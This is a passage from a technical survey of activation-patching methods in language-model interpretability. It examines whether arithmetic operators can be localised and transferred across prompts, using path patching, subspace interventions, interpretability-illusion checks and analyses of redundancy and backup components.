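Most of the operator effect found with symbols doesn't carry over to words. The interaction, which is the effect with words minus the effect with symbols, is $0.6 - 2.6 = -2.0$. Patching from "times" donors works almost as well with words as with symbols, but most of the rise with words also appears when the donor asks for a sum.

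The subtraction removes effects that the two donors share equally, such as damaging the run or making the model answer in digits. It works only if both averages cover the same prompt pairs, so *RouteVerify* compares donors only on pairs that have results for both and never counts a missing result as zero. The same logic can isolate the operands. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) patches between versions of one word problem that differ only in their numbers, using 1,387 pairs from 99 templates.

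Experiments often fill only one row of the table. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) copies the activity of selected neurons between symbols, text and code, using problems that a model solves in one format and fails in another. Its donors always have the same operator as the recipient. Some also have the same operands, so patching could transfer the correct answer itself. The study guards against this by including donors with different operands, and it also patches random neurons. But without a donor that has a different operator, it can't show that the neurons carry "plus" rather than something that helps with arithmetic more generally.

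The two-by-two estimate doesn't remove the effect of the answer, because 7 × 3 and 7 + 3 differ in size as well as in operator. Replacing "7 + 3 =" with "16 + 5 =" gives both donors the answer 21, at the price of larger operands. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Which Differences Matter?*, use a neater arrangement to test whether models follow stated rules. They cross two rules with two sets of facts so that the answers swap:

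$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ b & a \end{pmatrix}$$

Each answer then occurs once under each rule. This is easy to build for questions about a text. In "Anna sells a bike to Ben" the seller is Anna and the buyer is Ben, and in "Ben sells a bike to Anna" it is the other way round. For sums and products it is nearly impossible. If one pair of numbers is $x, y$ and the other is $u, v$, the swapped answers require

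$$(x-1)(y-1) + (u-1)(v-1) = 2$$

and the only solution in positive whole numbers with two different answers is 2 and 3 with 1 and 5 (2 + 3 = 5, 2 × 3 = 6, 1 + 5 = 6, 1 × 5 = 5).

This arrangement also makes the hybrid and reverse hybrid answers the same, so the output can't show whether the request or the story moved. It therefore works best alongside the ordinary design. It also helps to check that the model can answer all four prompts. A small Qwen model that Lai and colleagues trained on such rules got 53% of the individual questions right, but answered all four correctly in only 13% of the groups.

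### Do operator and format simply add up?

The interaction can also be measured in the activations themselves. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, did this for prompts that combine a persona with a task, such as asking Warren Buffett to recommend a book. Each combination needs four prompts: a baseline for both ($BB$), the persona only ($XB$), the task only ($BY$), and both together ($XY$). With $h$ as the residual-stream vector at one layer and position,

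$$\Delta_X = h_{XB} - h_{BB} \qquad \Delta_Y = h_{BY} - h_{BB} \qquad \Delta_{XY} = h_{XY} - h_{BB}$$

$$\text{Inter} = \Delta_{XY} - \Delta_X - \Delta_Y = (h_{XY} - h_{XB}) - (h_{BY} - h_{BB})$$

For the sums, let $X$ be the change from symbols to words and $Y$ the change from plus to times. The first bracket is what "times" adds when the sum is written in words, the second is what it adds when the sum is written in symbols, and the interaction is the difference between them. If the interaction is zero, a "times" vector from one format should work in the other.

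To test whether the interaction matters, Xu replaced the real vector $h_{XY}$ with the sum $h_{BB} + \Delta_X + \Delta_Y$ and measured how much the model's predictions for the next ten tokens changed. In Gemma 2 2B, at the last position of the prompt, the median KL divergence was 0.0004 nats at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10, 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. Two Qwen models showed the same rise with depth, with smaller values in the later layers. This suggests that persona and task combine almost additively in the early and middle layers.

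Results from patching early layers are weaker evidence than they look, because after a patch at layer 6 the model can still read the persona and the task from the prompt and might recover from almost any vector. Xu found that at layer 14, 16 of 24 unpatched replies contained words typical of the persona, compared with 14 when the summed vector was patched in and 1 when the prompt had no persona. When the patch subtracted the persona's contribution, 15 replies still contained such words, so a vector that should have failed did as well as the sum. In a prompt without the persona, even patching in the real vector $h_{XY}$ at layer 14 only reduced the divergence from the persona run from 3.05 to 2.64 nats.

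The interaction vector was sometimes large even where replacing the real vector with the sum barely changed the output, so an operator study should measure the interaction by patching rather than by the vector's size. Xu suggests, without testing it, that the next layer's normalisation, which rescales each vector before the layer processes it, removes part of the difference between the real vector and the sum.

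Opiełka and colleagues found nearly orthogonal function vectors for one task in two formats, but this doesn't establish that the operator's contribution differs between formats. The vectors also include the format's own contribution. If that is large, they will point in different directions even when "opposite" adds exactly the same vector in both formats. Subtracting the activations for a baseline prompt in each format before comparing the vectors would show whether the operator's contribution differs.

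### Four kinds of evidence for one attention head

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) makes the most thorough use of same-computation controls so far. It tests the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on five families of questions, with 25 items each: arithmetic, comparisons (which number is largest?), properties of digits (odd or even?), dates, and clock times. Factual questions serve as a sixth family for comparison.

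Quirke chose attention heads by ablation, setting a head's output to zero at every token and measuring how much log-probability the right answer lost. If $\Delta_f(h)$ is the loss that removing head $h$ causes in family $f$, the head's selectivity is

$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h)$$

The top five heads were cleanly selective in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family. The heads then faced three further tests. Qwen's clock-time questions, such as "What time is it 3 hours before 7:00?", are the clearest case:

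| Evidence | Question | Result for clock times in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Does removing the heads do damage? | five heads: 1.875 nats, against at most 0.486 in other families |
| Decodability | Can a probe read the task from the heads? | 77–91% accuracy at telling the families apart, across Qwen's families |
| Same-prompt repair | Does restoring the head's own output undo the damage? | top head: 82% when restored at the prompt, 6% at the answer |
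| Cross-prompt transfer | Does the head's output carry the operation to another prompt? | no more than a same-computation donor does |

For the last test, Quirke copied the top head's output from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209 nats, which makes that answer more than three times as likely. On its own, this would pass for a head that carries "add". But a donor with the recipient's own computation raised the same score by 1.338 nats. The operator-specific effect is

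$$1.209 - 1.338 = -0.129$$

Other answers rose along with the donor's answer, including some in an impossible format. Quirke concludes that the head moved the donor's general context rather than the operation.

The negative sign may be noise, because these results have no confidence intervals. This head is also in the model's first layer, so its output is a mix of individual tokens that no earlier layer has combined. Copying that output at every prompt position probably gives the later layers a blurred copy of the donor's text. That is consistent with the broad rise, but it makes the head unlikely to hold an operator the model has already computed.

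The other patches gave the following results.

| Model and questions | Heads | Change for donor's answer (nats) | Control or check | Top answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | top five | +1.328 | same computation: +1.600 | – |
| Qwen, arithmetic | top five | +0.460 | vanishes without the top head, which acts at the answer | – |
| Llama, digits | top five | +0.160 | same property: about 0 | 1.3% |
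| Llama, digits | third | +0.001 | – | 0.9% |
| Llama, digits | fourth | +0.093 | – | 0.3% |
| Llama, comparisons | second | −0.210 | same prompt: about 0 | 0% |
| Llama, comparisons | third | −0.015 | same prompt: about 0 | 0% |
| Llama, comparisons | second and third | −0.211 | same prompt: about 0 | – |
| Mistral, comparisons | top | +0.126 | lead over the right answer: +0.236, same relation +0.279 | 4.6% |
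| Mistral, comparisons | top five | +0.088 | accuracy: 73.0% to 64.5%, same answer 72.5% to 60.0% | 9.9% |
| Mistral, dates | top | +0.001 | – | 0% |
| Mistral, dates | top five | −0.006 | – | 0% |

The controls vary from row to row, so the two-by-two estimate is available for only a few rows. It is −0.272 for Qwen's five clock-time heads and −0.043 for Mistral's top comparison head (using the lead over the right answer). For Llama's five digit heads it is about +0.16, which looks like a small operator effect. Quirke counts this as a failure because the patch hardly ever changed the top answer. Requiring a changed answer is reasonable when testing for a working operator, but too strict for detecting a trace of one.

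A direction within another Qwen head came closest to success. Strengthening it raised the donor's answer in comparison questions by up to 0.222 nats, and the rise grew with the dose. But it changed none of the answers in ten close cases, and same-answer donors had similar effects.

Decodability was the weakest of the four kinds of evidence. Randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the question families at least as well as the selected heads.

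Quirke also tested whether an operator appears when it is one step in a longer calculation. In prompts of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$, the inner plus or minus was easy to read from Qwen's residual stream. The test added the average difference between plus and minus prompts while the model wrote its answer. For (6 + 2) × 3, success would mean answering 12 instead of 24. This happened in 0 of 32 trials in each direction, and again in 0 of 32 for $(a \pm b) + c$. With no successes in 32 trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is

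$$1 - 0.025^{1/32} \approx 0.109$$

The success rate is therefore unlikely to exceed about 11%, which is below the 30% the study had set in advance as the effect worth finding. In the multiplication prompts, the added vector barely affected the model in one of the two directions, so the result for that direction is weaker evidence. A matching experiment on Llama failed its validity checks, so it doesn't count for or against the result.

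### Could this test have found an operator?

A null result is more informative if the same method succeeds where an operator is known to be present. Quirke ran two such positive controls. In the first, a function vector for comparison questions raised Qwen's success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 in prompts that did not state an operation. When the prompt stated the opposite operation, the rate stayed at zero. So the method can supply a missing operation, but this vector could not override a stated one, which is what the transfer tests require.

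The second positive control did involve overriding. Quirke trained a two-layer transformer on addition and subtraction modulo 10 (keeping only the last digit) three times, from different random starting points. All three models learned the task perfectly, but only one held the operation in a compact form at the operator's position. In that model, adding the average difference between the operations raised the rate of overridden answers from 0.04 to 0.94. The best random vector of the same length reached 0.33, so even here a good part of the effect needed no operator information.

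Both positive controls used the residual stream, while the main tests moved the outputs of attention heads, so the controls don't show that the method would detect an operator carried by heads in a large model. The full transfer test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question family. The results are compatible with the success of request-patching, which replaces the whole vector at the last position, because that vector could contain the operator even if no single head, or group of five, carries enough of it.

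### A wrong operator that does half the work

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, did find an operator-specific effect in the same Qwen model. The task is to give the next item, the previous item or the mirror image in a fixed sequence, such as the numbers 0 to 15 or the letters a to p. Shan took the last-position vector for "the number before 3", subtracted the one for "the number after 3", and added the difference to a run on a prompt for the letter after i. If this transfers the operation, the answer should change from j to h. The donor prompt's operand and answer are both numbers, so copying either one wouldn't produce h.

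The score is the lead of h over j, rescaled so that 1 means a complete shift. At layers 20 and 21 of 28, the patch scored 0.554, averaged over both directions between numbers and letters. A vector of the same length for a different change of operation scored 0.287, which leaves 0.267 specific to the correct change. Random vectors of the same length scored about 0.03, so if they had been the only control, nearly the whole effect would have looked specific to the operation.

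Part of that 0.287 may be operator information. A vector that changes "next" into "mirror image" also moves the model away from "next", and lowering j alone raises the score. Reporting h and j separately would show how much of the effect comes from h.

The operator-specific part was 0.375 in one direction and 0.159 in the other. Of 36 combinations of wording, sequences and operations, only the one that gave these values passed on two separate sets of prompts, under rules that Shan fixed before seeing the second set. With a different wording of the same operations, the transfer between numbers and letters failed on the first set and passed on the second, so the result is well supported for only one prompt format.

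## How far can the location be narrowed below a whole layer?

A layer curve can show that the operator has reached the last position by, say, layer 14, but not which components moved it there. In Llama 3 8B, each layer has 32 attention heads and an MLP, which all write to the same vector of 4,096 numbers. Patching smaller pieces can identify the components responsible and separate information that a whole-vector patch moves together. It also makes mistakes more likely, because a search through thousands of heads or directions may find one that changes the answer for the wrong reason.

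A small share of the heads often accounts for most of the effect of patching. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that in GPT-J, patching 20 of the 448 heads restores more than 80% of the effect of patching all of them on addition problems. But a head's output stays in the residual stream, where every later head and MLP can read it. An ordinary patch could therefore give the same score whether a head in layer 14 brings "times" to "=" itself or only changes where a head in layer 16 attends.

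### Following one path

Path patching separates these routes. It comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small. Suppose a researcher suspects that a head in layer 14 (the sender) affects the answer through a head in layer 16 (the receiver). With "7 × 3 =" as the donor and "6 + 2 =" as the recipient, the steps are:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every attention head.
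2. Run it on the recipient again, with the sender's output taken from the donor. Freeze all other heads at their saved recipient values, but let the MLPs compute as usual.
3. During this run, record what the receiver would compute from its changed input, for instance its queries.
4. Run the model on the recipient one last time and replace only the receiver's queries with the recorded ones. Everything after the receiver computes as usual.

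Freezing the other heads in step 2 stops the sender from influencing the receiver through any head between them. In step 4 the sender has its normal output again, so the change can reach the answer only through the receiver. To measure the sender's direct effect, the researcher uses the final residual-stream vector as the receiver. This effect still includes routes through MLPs, since step 2 doesn't freeze them.

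Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running sum. Written out in full, the input $x$ enters in four places, and each can have its own value:

$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Suppose $f_0$ passes on its input unchanged, $f_1$ doubles its input, the recipient's $x$ is 1 and the donor's is 3. The recipient's output is 2(1 + 1) + 1 + 1 = 6. Patching the output of $f_0$ in the ordinary way sets both $x_3$ and $x_1$ to 3 and raises the output to 12. Changing only $x_1$ gives 8, so the direct effect is 2. Changing only $x_3$ gives 10, so the effect through $f_1$ is 4. The two effects add up to the full increase of 6 because the paths meet only in the final sum. The effects of paths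 that meet inside a nonlinear component may not add up to the full effect.

A real path may still be a small part of the mechanism. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard explanation of how transformers repeat text, such as completing "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" with "athan". One head marks each token with the token before it, and a later "induction head" looks for a token marked "N" and copies it. In a two-layer transformer, the paths in this explanation accounted for only 28.2% of what the induction heads do. Adding routes from the same tokens through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%. (On this scale, 100% means the same loss as the full model on every example.)

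### The heads that add one

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) used path patching in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* to find an operator that the model has to infer from examples. After "1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5, 3 + 3 =", the expected answer is 7. After an ordinary prompt with correct sums, it is 6. The two prompts have the same layout and operands, which removes most differences in format. All six models they tested got better at the altered sums with more examples, and Llama 3 8B and Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, were nearly perfect with eight.

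They did most of the patching in Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers of 16 heads. They copied one head's output at a time from the ordinary prompt into the altered one, along the direct path to the logits. They defined $F$ as the logit of the ordinary answer (6) minus the logit of the altered answer (7). The score was the normalised recovery of $F$ with a minus sign, so −100% means the model has fully returned to ordinary addition. Ten of the 672 heads scored more than 2% in either direction, and one head in layer 39 scored −27%.

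Four of the ten heads are in the last two layers and seem to finalise the answer. The other six, in layers 25 to 39, attend from the last "=" to the answers in the examples. Ye and colleagues used these six as receivers and found eight more heads, which attend from each example's answer to the "=" just before it. They suggest that the model has already predicted "2" at "1 + 1 =" before it reads the unexpected 3. The eight heads detect the mismatch at the 3, and the six carry "add one" from there to the last "=". This resembles the induction mechanism, except that the heads pass on a function instead of a token.

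The six heads are necessary for the altered sums. When Ye and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from the ordinary prompt, accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads changed very little. Setting the original six heads' outputs to zero also brought back ordinary addition, so the model needs these heads to take the extra step but not to add 3 and 3.

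To test what the heads write, the team added their outputs to prompts like "2 = 2, 3 =", where the model would normally answer 3. One head raised the logit of the next number, another lowered the logit of the number itself, a third lowered that of the number before it, and a fourth raised those of all larger digits. Together, the six heads and three weaker ones produced "add one". This is good evidence that the operator can move to a different kind of prompt, though the team measured changes in logits for ten inputs, not success rates. It also suggests caution about failed transfers of single heads, like some of Quirke's, since one head may hold only a fragment of the operator.

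The 18 heads don't account for everything. On average, $F$ was 7.17 for the ordinary prompt and −1.26 for the altered one. With only the 18 heads left to carry the altered examples' influence, it was 0.56, and the study reports this as recovering

$$\frac{7.17 - 0.56}{7.17 - (-1.26)} = 78.4\%$$

of the behaviour. But 0.56 is positive, so the reduced model still slightly preferred the ordinary answer. Adding six more heads raised the recovery to 89%, which is just enough to tip the average towards the altered answer.

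The search also used only four examples per prompt, and with so few the model got 33% of the altered sums right. The numbers ranged from 0 to 9, so the correct answer could easily appear among the examples. Gemma does better when the answer appears there, so copying may contribute. Copying is a less likely explanation for the "2 = 2" test.

Ye and colleagues found the same three groups of heads in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, though less clearly in Mistral. In Llama 3 8B, the heads that carry "add one" are in layers 23 and 26, while the last position already contains all the information needed for an ordinary sum by layer 17. In Llama 2 7B, the "add one" heads are in layers 29 to 31, while Todd and colleagues' ten strongest function-vector heads are all before layer 20. An operator that acts on a finished sum can apparently arrive much later than one that produces the sum.

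The same six Gemma heads matter for other tasks. Ye and colleagues tested adding two, multiple-choice questions with every answer shifted by one letter, a cipher that shifts letters by two, and addition in base 8, where 25 + 16 = 43. In all four, replacing the heads' outputs with those from the ordinary task lowered accuracy and made ordinary answers more common. The model kept some ability to do the cipher and the multiple-choice questions, so other heads must also contribute to those tasks.

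In base 8, the model applied the rule poorly even before any heads were replaced. When the ordinary result needed correcting, it made the right correction at most 16% of the time, and it changed 7% of the results that were already right. With the six heads replaced, it made no corrections in 300 sums. These tests show that the tasks depend on the same heads, but not that a head's output from one task would work in another.

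### Swapping dimensions between two signs

*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* narrows the search further, to single numbers within a vector. For example, "3 + 4 * 5 =" gives 23 if the model multiplies first and 35 if it works from left to right. At layer 0 of Llama 3.2-3B, the experiment swaps each dimension in turn between the vectors at "+" and "*", and ranks the dimensions by how much the swap raises the logit of 35. It then swaps the best dimension, the best two, the best three and so on, until 35 becomes the top answer. The number of dimensions needed shows how concentrated the relevant information is.

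The paper reports that this changed the top answer in "multiple instances" and plots two of them, "2 + 3 * 3 =" and "4 + 8 / 4 =", but it gives no success rate or typical number of swaps. The result is still interesting because swapping the two vectors completely should be much like swapping the signs, which would give "3 * 4 + 5 =", or 17. To reach 35, a partial swap has to change the order of the operations while leaving each operation in its place.

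This experiment is much weaker evidence than a transfer between prompts, because it picks the dimensions that raise 35 in this same prompt. Some combination of the about 3,000 dimensions might raise many other numbers too, and the paper reports no comparison with random dimensions or another target number. Also, "+" comes before "*" here, so the swap can't take anything about the multiplication from the vector at "+", only information about the plus sign itself or what came before it.

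A better test would be to choose the dimensions on one set of prompts and use them on another. For instance, a researcher could copy those dimensions at both signs from "(7 + 1) * 3 =" into "2 + 6 * 4 =". If the dimensions carry the order of operations, the answer should change from 26 to 32.

### The sum inside a month question

A subspace can combine many dimensions, and it doesn't have to line up with the individual numbers in the vector. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace by training. If the columns of a matrix $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the patch is

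$$\tilde{h} = h(R) + QQ^{\top}\big[h(D) - h(R)\big]$$

where $D$ is the donor and $R$ the recipient. Everything outside the subspace keeps the recipient's values. The training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts $Q$ until the patch produces the intended hybrid answer.

On the weekday questions, whole-vector patches couldn't move the donor's day without also moving the donor's count. By patching subspaces of only eight dimensions just before the MLP in layer 18, Feucht and colleagues could move either one alone. On pairs not used in training, this gave the intended answer 98.7% of the time for the day and 98.5% for the count. For plain additions, the same method separated the two numbers only 62–64% of the time, even with about twice as many dimensions. So when a whole-vector patch doesn't produce a hybrid answer, the two pieces of information may still be separable, but a subspace may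 not separate them cleanly.

A patch after the same MLP can move the result itself. When the donor is "three months after November" and the recipient is an ordinary addition, the patched model answers 14, because November is month 11 and 3 + 11 = 14. The patch combines the subspaces that DAS found for the results of the two tasks. At layer 18, more than 60% of such patches made the model output the donor's sum, counting answers with a stray hundred added, such as 114. The patches never made the model answer with a month. Donors whose sums were 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although both lead to March. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, as with "twenty months after October", the patch produced the right sum (here 30) 63% of the time.

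In the opposite direction, where a sum of 14 becomes "February", the patch worked in at least 40% of cases for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the success rate was close to the model's normal accuracy on questions with sums of the same size.

The model therefore answers a month question in two steps. It first adds, and has the sum by the end of layer 18. Later layers turn the sum into a month or leave it as a number, depending on the recipient. The instruction on whether to convert it must have arrived after the patched layer or been outside the patched subspace. Hour questions show the same order. A patch in the middle layers moves the full sum into an addition, while a later patch moves the finished hour. For "seven hours after 20:00", the middle-layer patch would move 27 and the later patch 3.

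Weekdays fit less well, because the patched numbers are consistently four too high, as if Monday were day 5. Feucht and colleagues don't claim to understand why.

They also narrowed the addition step to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. Setting these to zero lowered accuracy on plain additions from 95% to 24%, while removing all the MLP's other neurons lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that each track the sum with a different period, such as 2 (whether the sum is odd or even) or 10 (its last digit). But every task in the study involves adding, with no questions like "four months before July", so the study can't show whether these neurons would also subtract, or what causes them to add.

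### A direction that opens a new route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that patching a direction can produce the right answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. For example, suppose a component holds two numbers, $(h_1, h_2)$.

- $h_1$ is 1 when the prompt says "times" and −1 when it says "plus", but no later layer reads it.
- $h_2$ is 0 for both prompts. If it were ever positive, later layers would multiply.

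This component plays no part in choosing the operator. Now take the donor's activation, (1, 0), and patch it into the recipient's, (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections of the two activations on $v$ differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the result is

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The patch has used the difference in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$, and the model answers 12. Neither prompt would normally do this. Other patches reveal the problem:

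| Patch into "6 + 2 =" | Activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| the whole component | (1, 0) | 8 |
| the direction $v$ | (0, 1) | 12 |
| only the part of $v$ that later layers read | (−1, 0) | 8 |
| everything except $v$ | (0, −1) | pushed away from 12 |

The last row shows that the component contains two opposite effects, which normally cancel. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of check in Llama 3 8B. Patching a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions restored 78.8% of the accuracy lost by corrupting the prompt, and patching everything else restored 0%. The second result suggests that the rest contains no opposite effect, but if accuracy is already near zero before the patch, it can't fall further to reveal one, whereas a logit difference could.

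Makelov and colleagues found the problem in GPT-2 small. Their prompts named two people, such as Mary and John, and ended just before the name of the person John was giving something to, so the right next word was "Mary". They used DAS to find one direction in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP and one in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the right name's logit lead each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

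| Patch | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction fails both checks, while the residual-stream direction passes. An MLP like this one has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions can't affect anything later. This makes many directions like $h_1$ possible. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The residual stream is safer because everything the earlier layers contribute at that position passes through it.

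Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think such directions reflect how a network really spreads information over its activations. They also note that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that removing nearly half the lead is a lot for a single component, since several components normally contribute to the answer.

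Wu and colleagues also argue that one of the checks can reject a good direction. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the hidden values are $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so $h_3$ carries the signal. Removing the part of the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ that doesn't affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this shorter vector keeps only 20% of the effect. Rescaling the vector to length 1 restores the full effect, but the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also has the full effect when treated the same way. The check therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in a network with a single output. It is more informative for an MLP with 768 outputs.

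No single check can establish whether a subspace patch works through a false route. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a subspace patch never changes the vector by more than a whole-vector patch does, so the size of the change can't reveal a false route. A larger effect than the whole-vector patch is a warning sign, but the good residual-stream direction in the table also has a larger effect. Unusual activations aren't proof either, since *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes cases where they are harmless. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) therefore tests the available detectors on interventions already known to use either the right or the wrong mechanism.

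The month results are less vulnerable to this problem than results from most learned subspaces. They come from the residual stream, and Feucht and colleagues trained the subspaces on each task separately, so the training never rewarded using a month question to produce 14 in an addition. The equivalent for an operator subspace would be to train it on sums written in symbols and then test it, unchanged, on sums written in words.

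## What do a successful and a failed patch prove?

Patching can test whether a state is sufficient for a behaviour, by copying it into another run to see if the behaviour appears, or whether it is necessary, by replacing it in its own run to see if the behaviour disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first test denoising, because it copies a state from a "clean" run, which shows the behaviour, into a "corrupted" run, which doesn't. They call the reverse test noising, where the "noise" is the other prompt's activations, not random numbers.

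In operator experiments, a single patch is both denoising and noising. Copying the vector at "=" from "7 × 3 =" into "6 + 2 =" is denoising for multiplication and noising for addition. If the model's score for 12 rises, the copied vector was sufficient to make it multiply 6 and 2. If its score for 8 falls, the model may have needed the replaced vector to add, or the patch may only have damaged the run.

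"Sufficient" means sufficient given everything else in the run, including the recipient's 6 and 2. As in the "Nobel Peace" example, a successful patch also doesn't show which earlier components assembled the information.

### AND and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda use two tiny circuits to show why the direction of a patch matters. A component C produces the behaviour, and it depends on two others, A and B. In the clean run both are on, and in the corrupted run both are off. The table shows what happens if a researcher patches A alone:

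| Circuit | Denoising A (clean into corrupted) | Noising A (corrupted into clean) |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | on AND off = off, nothing returns | off AND on = off, the behaviour breaks |
| C = A OR B | on OR off = on, the behaviour returns | off OR on = on, nothing breaks |

Patching B gives the same results, and patching C works every time. Denoising one component at a time therefore finds only C in the AND circuit, and noising finds only C in the OR circuit.

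Now suppose that after layer 14 a model holds the operator both at its sign and at "=", and that the later layers multiply if either copy is "times":

| Copy at the sign | Copy at "=" | Answer for 6 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| times | times | 12 |
| times | plus | 12 |
| plus | times | 12 |
| plus | plus | 8 |

Copying "times" into either position of "6 + 2 =" gives 12. Copying "plus" into either position of "6 × 2 =" changes nothing, so a researcher who ran only this second experiment would wrongly conclude that neither position holds the operator. The model multiplies if either position holds "times" and adds only if both hold "plus". We can't know in advance how a model resolves a conflict between two copies, so the remedy is to patch in both directions, and to patch the two positions together as well as separately. Replacing both copies in "6 × 2 =" would give 8 and reveal the redundancy.

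A real experiment can give equally lopsided results. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied the plus and minus signs that five open models write in the middle of long calculations (4 × 4 determinants and integration by parts). They collected solutions in which one wrong sign spoiled otherwise correct work. Just before the sign, they replaced one layer's state with an average from other runs. Averages from correct solutions repaired almost none of the errors, but averages from wrong solutions, at the strongest setting, broke 79 of 107 correct solutions in Mistral-Small and none of 130 in Llama 3.3 70B. The asymmetry need not come from an AND circuit. Agarwal and colleagues attribute it to some of these layers pushing towards minus in correct and wrong solutions alike, so that the state from a correct solution contains nothing that would repair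 an error.

### Why a failed patch is weak evidence

The simplest reason is redundancy. Agarwal and colleagues also removed the part of a layer's output that favours one sign over the other. Removing it from one layer hardly affected the model's preference, except in Llama's last layers. Removing it from five layers at once lowered the wrong sign's lead in Llama by 4.25 logits on determinants and 7.09 on integrals, more than any of 40 random sets of five layers did. In Phi-4, even replacing the outputs of the fifteen top-contributing layers with their averages lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits, compared with a median lead of 17.8.

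Backup components are a different problem, because they do little until something else fails. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described them in a 7-billion-parameter model of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at the last position with its output on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the model's top answer. After they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

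Suppose, for example, that one attention layer adds 5 to the logit of 12, and that 12 leads 8 by 3. Without backup, removing the layer's contribution would put 8 ahead by 2. If later layers restore 70% of the loss, the lead falls by only 1.5 and the model still answers 12. The exact-answer rate would not change, but the logit difference would halve. The 70% comes from one model recalling facts, so it may well differ for operators. McGrath and colleagues also found that compensation tracked the size of the loss well only in the intermediate layers. The last layers have few layers after them that could compensate.

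Later layers may also undo a patch. The last position can read the recipient's own sign again, as described earlier, but layers also seem to have a more general tendency to counteract the ones before them. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the two additions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Enlarging the earlier layer's contribution increased the correction, so the next layer does respond to it. The correction was also more frequent at numbers and punctuation than at ordinary words, which is a problem for patching sums.

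If the two additions are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means that the next layer cancels a fifth of what the previous one wrote, which is too little to explain a complete failure. However, Patrawala and colleagues also found that the next layer removes some directions almost entirely and reinforces others. A patch of one layer's output could therefore vanish if the operator lay in one of the removed directions, though they didn't test operators. Cancellation should weaken a patch of the whole residual stream less, since that patch replaces the work of many layers and not just the latest addition.

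### Facts that no single layer holds

The remaining reason is that the information may be spread over several layers. The most detailed evidence for this concerns operands rather than operators. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg used 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and asked which layers must process the name before the model can answer "German".

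They first looked for the layer where this processing finishes. They copied the state at the name after a given layer into all later layers at the same position, and took the earliest layer for which the model still answered "German". Then they searched for layers that the model could skip. Only a few chosen layers processed Merkel's name, each passing its output directly to the next. The layers in between received states from a prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". At each step, the search skipped as many layers as it could while the model still answered "German". The result is a path, a set of layers that together suffice for that answer. A second search allowed paths to end later in the network.

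| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of the first path, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Mean layer where the first path ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean length of the second path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Mean layer where the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

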